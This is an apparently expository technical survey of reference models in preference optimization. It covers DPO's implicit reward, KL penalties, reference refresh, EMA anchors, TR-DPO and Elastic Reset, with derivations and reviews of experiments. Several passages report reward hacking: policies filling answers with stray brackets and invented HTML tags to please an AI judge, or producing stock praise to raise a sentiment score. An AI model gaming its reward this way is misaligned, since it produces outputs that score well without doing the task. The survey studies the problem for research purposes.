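# Resetting or Updating the Reference Model During Preference Optimization

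## What the reference model does and why one would change it

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. It starts from a model that already writes fluent text and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to a prompt, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. Most methods keep two copies of the model in memory. Training changes one copy, the *policy*, and a penalty measures how far it has moved from the other, the *reference model*.

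The policy and the reference both begin as copies of the *starting model*, usually the SFT model, and the standard recipe keeps the reference fixed throughout training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) contrasts this with classical PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind much early preference training), which compares the policy with its previous version. Some newer methods partly return to the older approach by updating the reference during training. A related method keeps the reference fixed and moves the policy backwards. The possible benefit of either approach depends on the reference's role in the training objective.

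### Reward minus β times KL

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), such pairs first train a *reward model* $r(x,y)$, a network that gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability of a preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

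Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it.

The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

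Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$; $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and over answers that the policy itself writes. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference:

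$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Both averages are over the same prompts and the policy's own answers. To estimate the KL divergence, one samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. If every answer the policy writes is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and has no upper limit. Swapping the two models can change the value, so a KL figure is hard to interpret unless one knows which models it compares and in what order.

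The objective has an exact best solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is therefore the reference with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. Suppose the reference is split evenly between two answers with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. An answer that the reference almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very large relative to $\beta$. A different reference means a different destination, even with the same reward and the same $\beta$.

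### DPO and its implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from this solution, needs no separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of $Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the preference pairs:

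$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$h(y)$ is DPO's *implicit reward* for the answer $y$. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of that answer and the reference's. The reward is zero when the two models give the answer the same probability, as they do for every answer when training begins. The loss then falls as the preferred answer's reward increases relative to the rejected answer's.

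The preferred answer can gain on the rejected one without becoming more probable. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) points out that in practice both answers usually lose probability during DPO, the rejected one faster. Some of that probability goes to text that appears nowhere in the preference data. Although DPO is derived from an objective with an explicit KL penalty, its loss compares the policy with the reference only on the answers in the dataset.

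### What the penalty is for

Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as both a language prior and a trust region, meaning a neighbourhood where the reward is still reliable.

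*Overoptimization* means that true quality falls while the training signal still improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the *gold reward model*) in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell. In the reinforcement-learning runs, it fitted the curve $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and quality falls if the policy moves further from the starting model.

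In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. The model's accuracy started at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% when trained without a penalty and rose to 55.5% when trained with a KL penalty. In runs with a smaller policy, answers filled up with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly.

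The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The errors that matter are the ones in the direction that training pushes. Dropping the reward model does not remove the problem, since DPO and its relatives show a similar decline at large KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

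*Drift* is any movement of the policy away from the starting model, and *language drift* is the part of it that damages fluency or meaning. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) translated French into English and then the English into German, with only the German counting during training. Plain reinforcement learning improved the German but made the English worse. The English scored 29.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 36.3 for a frozen French-to-English model. Something similar now happens in reasoning models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." They study reinforcement learning on checkable answers rather than on preference pairs, but there too the reward doesn't depend on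 whether the intermediate text is readable.

The *alignment tax* is the loss of other abilities during alignment. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a full set of harmlessness preferences. Accuracy on unseen preference pairs rose from 45.25% to 53.92%, but the average over five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics fell from 76.86 to 71.44. The run used an ordinary fixed reference, so the standard penalty does not prevent the tax.

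The loss can also vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. In Yuan's DPO experiment on financial filings (*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, 2026), the model lost 30 points on sorting queries into categories and about half a point on extracting fields from text. By contrast, *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) reports that DPO on ordinary chat data preserved or improved the mathematics scores of reasoning models. It seems safest to measure the tax for each model and dataset.

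### The dilemma

Moving away from the starting model can harm the policy, and a large β with a fixed reference limits that movement. But the policy also has to move away to improve. With a fixed reference, further training no longer improves the objective once the next gain in reward would be offset by an equal increase in the penalty, even if the policy could still get better.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty can lower a policy's score. When they replaced the judge model with a rule that checks the answer, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52.1% on the same mathematics problems without a penalty and 44.2% with one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was half a point. They note that developers of some recent models have dropped the penalty for such tasks. Gao and colleagues had already found that the penalty behaved much like stopping the run early. It changed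 how far the policy moved from the reference model, but not its gold score at a given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Theory also supports changing the reference. Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any cap on language drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. They do not establish how much higher, and for many tasks the gain may be very small. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the probability of the best answers can collapse even while average reward climbs, and learning then stalls. A strong penalty prevents the collapse but keeps the policy far from the optimum. Their remedy is a strong penalty for moving away from a reference that is repeatedly updated to match the policy, so that many small, safe improvements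 add up. Their guarantee is about reward and does not cover abilities that the reward does not measure.

A moving reference may weaken those abilities. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) states that using the SFT model as the reference helps the policy keep its general capabilities, while using the previous version of the policy limits the size of a single update. A long series of small updates can still take the policy far from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this, arguing that distance from the SFT model is not a fault in itself if the metrics improve. That is reasonable, but only for the abilities the metrics measure.

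*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares preference methods on Mistral-7B. Standard DPO scored 41.8 on school mathematics and 26.8 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction-following. α-DPO, a variant whose reference blends the SFT model with the evolving policy, scored higher on instruction-following (32.3) but much lower on mathematics (29.3). The two losses also differ in other ways, so the reference may not be the cause. Testing only instruction-following would have made the change look like an improvement.

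### Four choices, and two meanings of "reset"

One can respond to the dilemma in four ways, leaving aside methods that do without a reference altogether.

| Choice | What happens during training | What the penalty compares the policy with |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference | Only the policy changes | The starting model |
| Refresh the reference | At intervals, a copy of the current policy replaces the reference | The policy as it stood at the last refresh |
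| Average the reference | After each step, some of the policy's weights go into the reference | A running average of the policy's past weights |
| Keep the reference and reset the policy | At intervals, the policy's own weights go back to an earlier or averaged state | The starting model |

TR-DPO, the method of Gorbatovski and colleagues, has a refreshing version and an averaging version. Elastic Reset belongs in the last row. In the two middle rows, the KL divergence from the reference no longer measures drift, because it can stay small throughout a run while the divergence from the starting model keeps growing.

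The averaging in the third row, and in Elastic Reset, is an *exponential moving average* (EMA). After each training step $t$, the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ take in a little of the policy's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

The decay rate $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. Weights from $k$ steps ago are multiplied by $(1-\eta)\eta^k$, so older versions count for less but never disappear. With $\eta = 0.99$, the average lags about 100 steps behind the policy. The average begins at the starting weights, which keep a direct share of $\eta^t$ after $t$ steps. At this decay rate, that share is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

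TR-DPO's *soft update* uses the same formula with $\alpha = 1-\eta$, but the speed can be very different. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the reference trails the policy by less than one step on average, so it retains little of the policy's earlier weights. An *EMA anchor* is a reference whose weights follow an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, usually a slow one.

Papers use the word "reset" for opposite changes. Huang and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues use "reference reset" to mean moving the reference forward to the current policy. This leaves the model's answers unchanged at first but lets the policy drift further. In Elastic Reset, Noukhovitch and colleagues move the policy back, which immediately changes the model's answers and undoes some of the drift. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses "reset" in a third sense, to mean restarting text generation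 from a half-finished answer. From here on, *reference refresh* means replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy, and *policy reset* means moving the policy's weights back.

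## How moving the reference changes the constraint

With a fixed reference, the penalized objective has one best policy, and further training can only bring the model closer to it. Refreshing the reference changes the objective, and the new best policy lies further from the starting model.

### The optimum for one reference

Recall that the best policy for a single reference is $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. To prove this, solve the formula for the reward and put the result back into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

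$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest at $\pi^*$. Huang and colleagues use the same rearrangement. It also shows that if training stops before the policy reaches $\pi^*$, the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

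### Repeated refreshes and a smaller β

Now suppose that training reaches this optimum, copies the policy into the reference, and starts again with the same reward and the same β. Call each such cycle a round, and write $\pi_0$ for the starting model. The first round ends at $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\propto$ means "equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one". The second round tilts $\pi_1$ by the same factor, so it ends at $\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds,

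$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,i\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/(\beta/i)}$$

After $i$ rounds, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, the optimal policy is the same as for a single problem with the starting model as reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$. For example, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ lead to the same policy as one long run at $\beta = 0.05$. Huang and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both derive this.

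The $\beta/i$ result assumes that the reward stays the same in every round and that training solves each round fully before the refresh. If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents still add up, and the endpoint is the optimum for the average of the rewards at $\beta/i$. If training stops short, the next round starts from wherever the policy got to. Many schedules refresh after a preset number of steps, whether or not the policy has converged, so in practice $\beta/i$ indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

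For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, with the starting model giving the better one with probability 0.2. The better answer's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1.

| Round | Probability of the better answer | KL from the current reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1.27 |
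| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.45 |

The reference in each row is the policy from the row above, except in the first row, where it is the starting model. With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at 0.40 however long training continued. With a fixed reference and β = 0.2, it would reach 0.97 in one round.

By the fifth round, the penalty measures a divergence of only 0.02, while the policy's divergence from the starting model is 1.45. The third column sums to 0.38, which is also well below that total. For small steps in one direction, KL grows with the square of the distance, so the divergences of several short steps add up to less than the divergence of the whole move.

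Refreshing the reference matters most for answers that start out rare. An answer with a starting probability of one in a thousand and the same advantage in reward reaches 0.27% in the first round and passes 50% in the seventh. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the probability of a whole answer can still be extremely small.

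Mistakes in the reward compound in the same way. If the reward model wrongly scores one of two equally good answers 0.5 higher, then at β = 1 the first round multiplies the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's by about 1.6. After five rounds, the ratio is about 12 times its starting value.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the formula with real training on a summarization task. One run used β = 0.3 and refreshed the reference every 200 steps. The other kept the starting model as its reference and used β = 0.06, one-fifth as large. At step 1,200, where they expected the runs to match, both scored roughly the same on the reward model used for training. But the gold reward model scored the refreshed run considerably higher, and lowering β on a schedule without refreshes did not close the gap. The formula predicted the training reward fairly well but did not predict the difference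 in quality, because it describes only the endpoint of ideal training, and two real runs can earn the same training reward with different policies.

### A reference that trails behind the policy

An EMA anchor never jumps to the policy. It follows a little at every step, so there are no separate rounds to solve. The useful quantity here is the *lag*, the gap between the policy's weights and the anchor's:

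$$\delta_t = \theta_t - \bar\theta_t$$

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out how the lag develops. They start from the fact that, when two models are close, the KL divergence between them is roughly quadratic in the difference of their weights. Along one direction in the space of weights,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_t}\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta_t}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\delta_t^2$$

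The curvature $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities change when the weights move in that direction. Each independent direction has its own $\lambda$, an eigenvalue of the model's Fisher information matrix, and the calculation treats each direction separately. The slope of this KL is $\lambda\delta_t$, so the penalty pulls the model toward the reference in proportion to the lag.

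Let $g$ be the slope of the reward in the same direction and $\alpha$ the learning rate. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the mixing weight in TR-DPO.) One training step then changes the policy and the anchor as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha g - \alpha\beta\lambda\,\delta_t, \qquad \bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here the average takes in the policy's weights from just before the step, a one-step difference from the earlier EMA formula. Once the anchor has moved, its distance from the old policy weights is $\eta\delta_t$. The policy's own step then adds $\alpha g - \alpha\beta\lambda\delta_t$, which gives the lag equation:

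$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + \alpha g$$

If the lag settles, $\delta_{t+1}$ equals $\delta_t$, and solving for it gives

$$\delta_* = \frac{\alpha g}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

The policy does not stop when the lag settles. Putting $\delta_*$ back into the policy's update gives its movement per step:

$$\alpha g - \alpha\beta\lambda\,\delta_* = \alpha g\cdot\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

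Without a penalty, the policy would move by $\alpha g$ at each step. The fraction is the share of that speed that remains under the penalty. With $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.09$, it is 0.01/0.10, or a tenth. The lag settles at $10\alpha g$. The anchor closes 1% of the lag at each step, so it moves by $0.1\alpha g$, the same as the policy, and the distance between them stays constant.

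With a fixed reference, $\eta = 1$ and the fraction is zero. The policy moves until the penalty's pull equals the reward's, at $\delta = g/(\beta\lambda)$, and stays there.

In the next table, $\alpha\beta\lambda$ stays at 0.09 and only the decay rate changes. Lengths are in free steps, and the policy and the anchor start at the same point.

| Decay rate $\eta$ | Steady lag | Share of free speed | Distance from the start after 1,000 steps |
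|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference is the previous step's policy) | 0.9 | 92% | 918 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 53% | 529 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 10% | 109 |
| 0.999 | 11.0 | 1.1% | 22 |
| 1 (fixed reference) | 11.1 | 0% | 11 |

The lag is almost the same in the last three rows, so the penalty is nearly the same size. Yet the policy with $\eta = 0.99$ ends up ten times as far from the start as the policy with a fixed reference, and its KL from the reference is about a fifth lower.

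A fixed reference therefore limits how far the policy can move in total, while a moving reference, including one that is refreshed periodically, limits how fast it can move. In the two-answer example, the log odds of the better answer rise by exactly 1 in every round. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version for a simplified model in which only the weights on a fixed set of features change and the reward is linear in those features. Each fully solved round moves these weights by the same amount in the same direction, and halving β doubles that amount. With a moving reference, how far the policy ends up from where it started also depends on the number of rounds.

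The limit slows the weights only to the extent that moving them changes the model's answers. In a direction where $\lambda$ is close to zero, the answers hardly change, so the weights can move at almost full speed. Where $\alpha\beta\lambda$ is 0.9 rather than 0.09 and $\eta = 0.99$, the policy keeps only about 1% of its free speed.

I expect the pattern in the table to carry over to real training better than any particular row. The calculation assumes that $g$ and $\lambda$ barely change while the lag settles, that the policy stays close enough to the anchor for the quadratic formula to hold, and that training uses plain gradient steps. Zhang and Ba instead train with Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight. With their learning rate of one in a million and β = 0.001, the formula would give $\alpha\beta\lambda = 0.09$ only in directions with a curvature of 90 million, though Adam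 makes this comparison loose. They also update the anchor only every ten iterations, so their decay rate of 0.99 behaves more like 0.999 applied at every iteration.

The push from a moving reference comes from $g$, so it weakens as the reward runs out of room to grow. In the two-answer example, the KL from the starting model can never exceed log 5, about 1.61, because the better answer started with a probability of one fifth. There is no such limit nearby when a reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer or stranger answers.

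### When the lag settles

The lag only reaches its steady value if the errors around it die out. According to the lag equation, each step multiplies the remaining error by $\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda$. In the example this factor is 0.9, so after 44 steps less than 1% of the initial error is left. The error dies out in every direction if the factor lies between −1 and 1. It can never reach 1, since $\eta$ is below 1 and the other term only lowers it. The condition is therefore

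$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1+\eta$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Zhang and Ba distinguish three cases:

- If $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}$ is at most $\eta$, the lag approaches its steady value smoothly.
- Between $\eta$ and $1+\eta$, the lag overshoots in the steepest directions and swings back and forth, but the swings get smaller. With $\eta = 0.99$ and $\alpha\beta\lambda = 1.5$, the factor is −0.51, so the error changes sign at each step and roughly halves.
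- Above $1+\eta$, the swings grow. At 2.1 they get 11% larger with every step.

A large β can destabilize training if the learning rate stays the same, because the penalty pulls the policy back so hard that it overshoots the point where it should settle. The limit is 2 for a fixed reference and 1.99 for an anchor with $\eta = 0.99$, so a slow average reduces stability very little. A reference that copies the previous step's policy has a limit of only 1.

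Nobody can compute $\lambda_{\max}$ exactly for a large model, but Zhang and Ba give an upper bound that one can estimate from answers sampled from the policy. The estimate is the average squared length of the gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. The bound is probably much larger than $\lambda_{\max}$ because it adds up the curvatures in all directions.

A run is "stable" here if the policy stays at a steady distance from the reference model. Both may still be moving steadily away from the starting model, so a run that is stable throughout can lose fluency or other abilities.

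### Why the name "trust region"

Gorbatovski and colleagues call their methods Trust Region methods because they resemble an older family of algorithms that limit each update to a set range around the current policy. The best known is TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the predecessor of PPO.

TRPO uses samples from the current policy to estimate how well a changed policy would perform, weighting each sample by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this estimate matches the true improvement, in both value and slope, where the two policies are identical. The error grows as the policies move apart. TRPO therefore increases the estimated improvement only within a limited distance of the current policy, then collects new samples and re-centers the region on the new policy.

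Recent methods for language models apply the limit in different places. *QUATRO* (2026) maximizes the expected reward for each prompt while keeping the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one below a bound. *TROLL* (2025) sets the bound for every token and replaces any next-token distribution that exceeds it with the nearest one that satisfies it.

A penalty is the softer form of such a bound. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the coefficient of its KL penalty as a Lagrange multiplier, which corresponds to a region of a certain radius. The paper uses the term "trust region" even though its reference is fixed, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether the region moves.

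TR-DPO does move the reference, but it differs from TRPO in another way. TRPO limits the KL divergence of each update, whereas TR-DPO fixes only β, the weight on a KL penalty. In the two-answer example, β was 1 in every round, but the KL divergence per round fell from 0.12 to 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.12 means that the probability of any answer or group of answers changed by at most about 24 percentage points, and a KL of 0.02 lowers that limit to 10 points. Someone who wants equal steps has to adjust β during training or set an explicit bound on the KL.

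TRPO relies on an estimate made from the current policy's samples. New samples make the estimate reliable around the new policy, so the trust region should move too. In preference training, the penalty also has to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. That area depends on the answers the reward model was trained on, and refreshing the reference doesn't change it. The higher gold scores in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment show that a policy can still do well after several refreshes. But a refreshed reference is not evidence that the reward model is still reliable near it. Checking that requires fresh judgements of the policy's current answers.

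## Resetting the policy to an average of itself: Elastic Reset

Elastic Reset periodically resets the policy to an average of itself and leaves the reference model unchanged. Noukhovitch and colleagues published the method in 2023 as a way to get more reward with less drift, without changing the training objective.

### The algorithm

The policy $\theta$, its moving average $\bar\theta$ and the starting model $\theta_0$ have identical weights when training begins. The starting model stays frozen.

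1. Update the policy with an ordinary step of reinforcement learning, including the KL penalty if the run has one.
2. Update the average: $\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$.
3. After every $n$ steps, copy the average into the policy. Then copy the starting weights into the average.
4. Go back to the first step.

The order of the two copying steps matters. If the starting weights were copied into the average first, the policy would then return all the way to the starting model.

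PPO also trains a value function, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. PPO reinforces answers that do better than predicted. Elastic Reset keeps the value function when it resets the policy. The value function's predictions may be too high at first, because it learned from a policy that had trained for longer, but it doesn't have to learn the task again.

The KL reference stays fixed, so the penalty still measures drift from the starting model, and the resets don't change which policy is best under the objective.

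So if every stretch of training ran to convergence, Elastic Reset would end at the same policy as an ordinary run. Any advantage must come from how the policy changes in real runs before they converge.

### Where the idea comes from

Resets had already helped in other kinds of reinforcement learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues found that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then learn less from what comes later. They addressed this by periodically giving some or all of the agent's layers new random weights. The agent kept its replay buffer, a store of past experience, so it could relearn quickly.

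Resetting a language model to random weights would destroy its command of language, so the obvious alternative is to reset it to the starting model. But PPO has no replay buffer. It makes a few passes over each batch of answers and then discards them, so a policy reset to the starting model would have to relearn the task from new answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues reset the policy to the average instead to shorten this recovery, since the average retains some of what the policy has learned.

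Elastic Reset's other precursor is iterated learning, which began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu et al., 2020) applied it to translation models. One copy of the model trains on the reward for a while, then a copy saved before that training learns to imitate its output and replaces it. Elastic Reset has a similar aim but averages weights instead, so it needs no imitation stage.

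### Translation with a hidden middle step

The first of the three experiments uses the French–English–German translation task described earlier, in which only the German translation earns a reward. Its base training algorithm is REINFORCE, which samples outputs and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward.

Noukhovitch and colleagues used the German BLEU score to measure task performance and the English BLEU score to measure how far the intermediate English had drifted. They compared Elastic Reset with REINFORCE, a KL penalty, and multitask training, which continues to train the model on example translations alongside the reward. Elastic Reset achieved the best results on this benchmark at the time.

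This is a good test of drift because the English score comes from human translations and plays no part in the reward. Drift is also unusually easy to measure here, because each French sentence has a known meaning and a human translation to compare with, whereas an open-ended chat answer has neither. The models were small.

### Film reviews with GPT-2

In the second experiment, GPT-2 completes film reviews from IMDB and earns a higher reward for more positive text, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The task comes from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) by Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues. The model sees up to 64 tokens of a review and writes 48 more. The check on fluency is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

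The paper's PPO runs without resets show a trade-off between reward and fluency. A target KL sets how far the policy should move from the starting model. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO, target KL 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 |
| PPO, target KL 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO, no KL limit | 0.838 | 41.9 |

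Without the penalty, the model learned to write stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked people to rate the completions and found that removing the penalty raised the average sentiment rating from 3.58 to 4.36 but lowered the average coherence rating from 3.46 to 3.16. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so the coherence result is less certain than the sentiment result.

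Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elastic Reset outperformed all their baselines on this task. But they measured reward with models similar to the one the policy had trained against, so a higher score could partly reflect overoptimization. The last row of the table shows how high the sentiment score can go while the text gets worse. The perplexity results matter more because the policy did not train to improve perplexity.

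The task is also sensitive to settings unrelated to resets, such as the discount factor, which determines how much a later reward counts towards earlier tokens. In the original PPO runs, raising it from 0.95 to 1 increased perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0, almost as much as removing the KL limit did. A small lead for one algorithm could therefore disappear under different settings.

### A technical chatbot and five programming problems

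The largest experiment used StackLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with Elastic Reset on reward and perplexity, and tested whether the model could still write code. They concluded that Elastic Reset produced a more capable and better aligned chatbot. The reward again came from a model like the one used in training.

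HumanEval, the coding test, is separate from the reward. The model solved 11.0% of HumanEval problems before reinforcement learning, 7.8% after PPO and 11.0% after Elastic Reset. Elastic Reset seems to have avoided the alignment tax that PPO imposed.

But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap of 3.2 percentage points is about five problems. No whole number of problems gives 7.8% (thirteen would give 7.9%), so the scores probably average several attempts at each problem.

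For a score $p$ on $N$ problems, the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the score of 11.0% and 2.1 points for the score of 7.8%. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.2 points, as large as the difference.

Both models attempted the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem would be more precise. In the case most favorable to Elastic Reset, it solved five problems that PPO failed and failed none that PPO solved. If the two models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model one time in 16. The evidence would be weaker if each model had also solved some problems that the other missed. These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

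The HumanEval result is encouraging but weak evidence. The matching scores of 11.0% don't show that Elastic Reset preserved all of the model's coding ability, since a test this small could easily miss a loss of a few points.

### How far back a reset goes

Elastic Reset is usually explained as pulling the policy back towards the starting model while keeping some of its progress. Whether it does so depends on how much of the starting model remains in the average at the reset. That share is $\eta^n$, where $n$ is the number of updates since the last reset. Noukhovitch and colleagues used decay rates $\eta$ of 0.99 to 0.995, which give the average a memory of roughly 100 to 200 updates.

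A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy moves away from the starting model at a constant speed, and take its movement between two updates of the average as the unit of distance. If the policy starts an interval at the starting model, the average ends the interval behind it by

$$\ell = \frac{\eta\,(1-\eta^n)}{1-\eta}$$

Now suppose the policy begins an interval at distance $p$ from the starting model. It moves to $p+n$, and the reset then takes it back to

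$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta^n)\,p + n - \ell$$

The factor $1-\eta^n$ appears because the average began the interval at the starting model and the policy began at $p$. Over many intervals, the distance just after a reset settles at $(n-\ell)/\eta^n$. The next table uses $\eta = 0.995$.

| Updates of the average between resets | Share of starting weights left | Movement undone by the first reset | Eventual distance just after a reset |
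|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 92% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 37% | 63% | 202 |
| 1,700 | 0.02% | 12% | 7.5 million |

With 17 updates between resets, Elastic Reset is almost a full restart. With 200, it limits how far the policy can move while keeping some progress, as intended. With 1,700, the limit is too distant to have any practical effect, because each reset takes the policy back only about 200 updates before training continues.

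The smallest and largest intervals in the table come from two ways of counting steps in the IMDB experiment. In the original PPO set-up, each round of training generates 1,280 tokens and makes five passes over them in batches of 64, or 100 gradient steps. Fifty rounds make 64,000 tokens and 5,000 gradient steps, so the 64,000 "updates" in the Elastic Reset experiment appear to be generated tokens. The documentation for AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, the library used for the IMDB runs, also counts training in rounds, each collecting a fixed number of token-by-token steps.

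The same decay rate can have very different effects depending on how often the average is updated. Resets are about a third of a run apart, which is roughly 17 rounds, or 1,700 gradient steps. If the average is updated after every gradient step, the bottom row applies. If it is updated once per round, the top row applies, and the method is close to restarting from the starting model.

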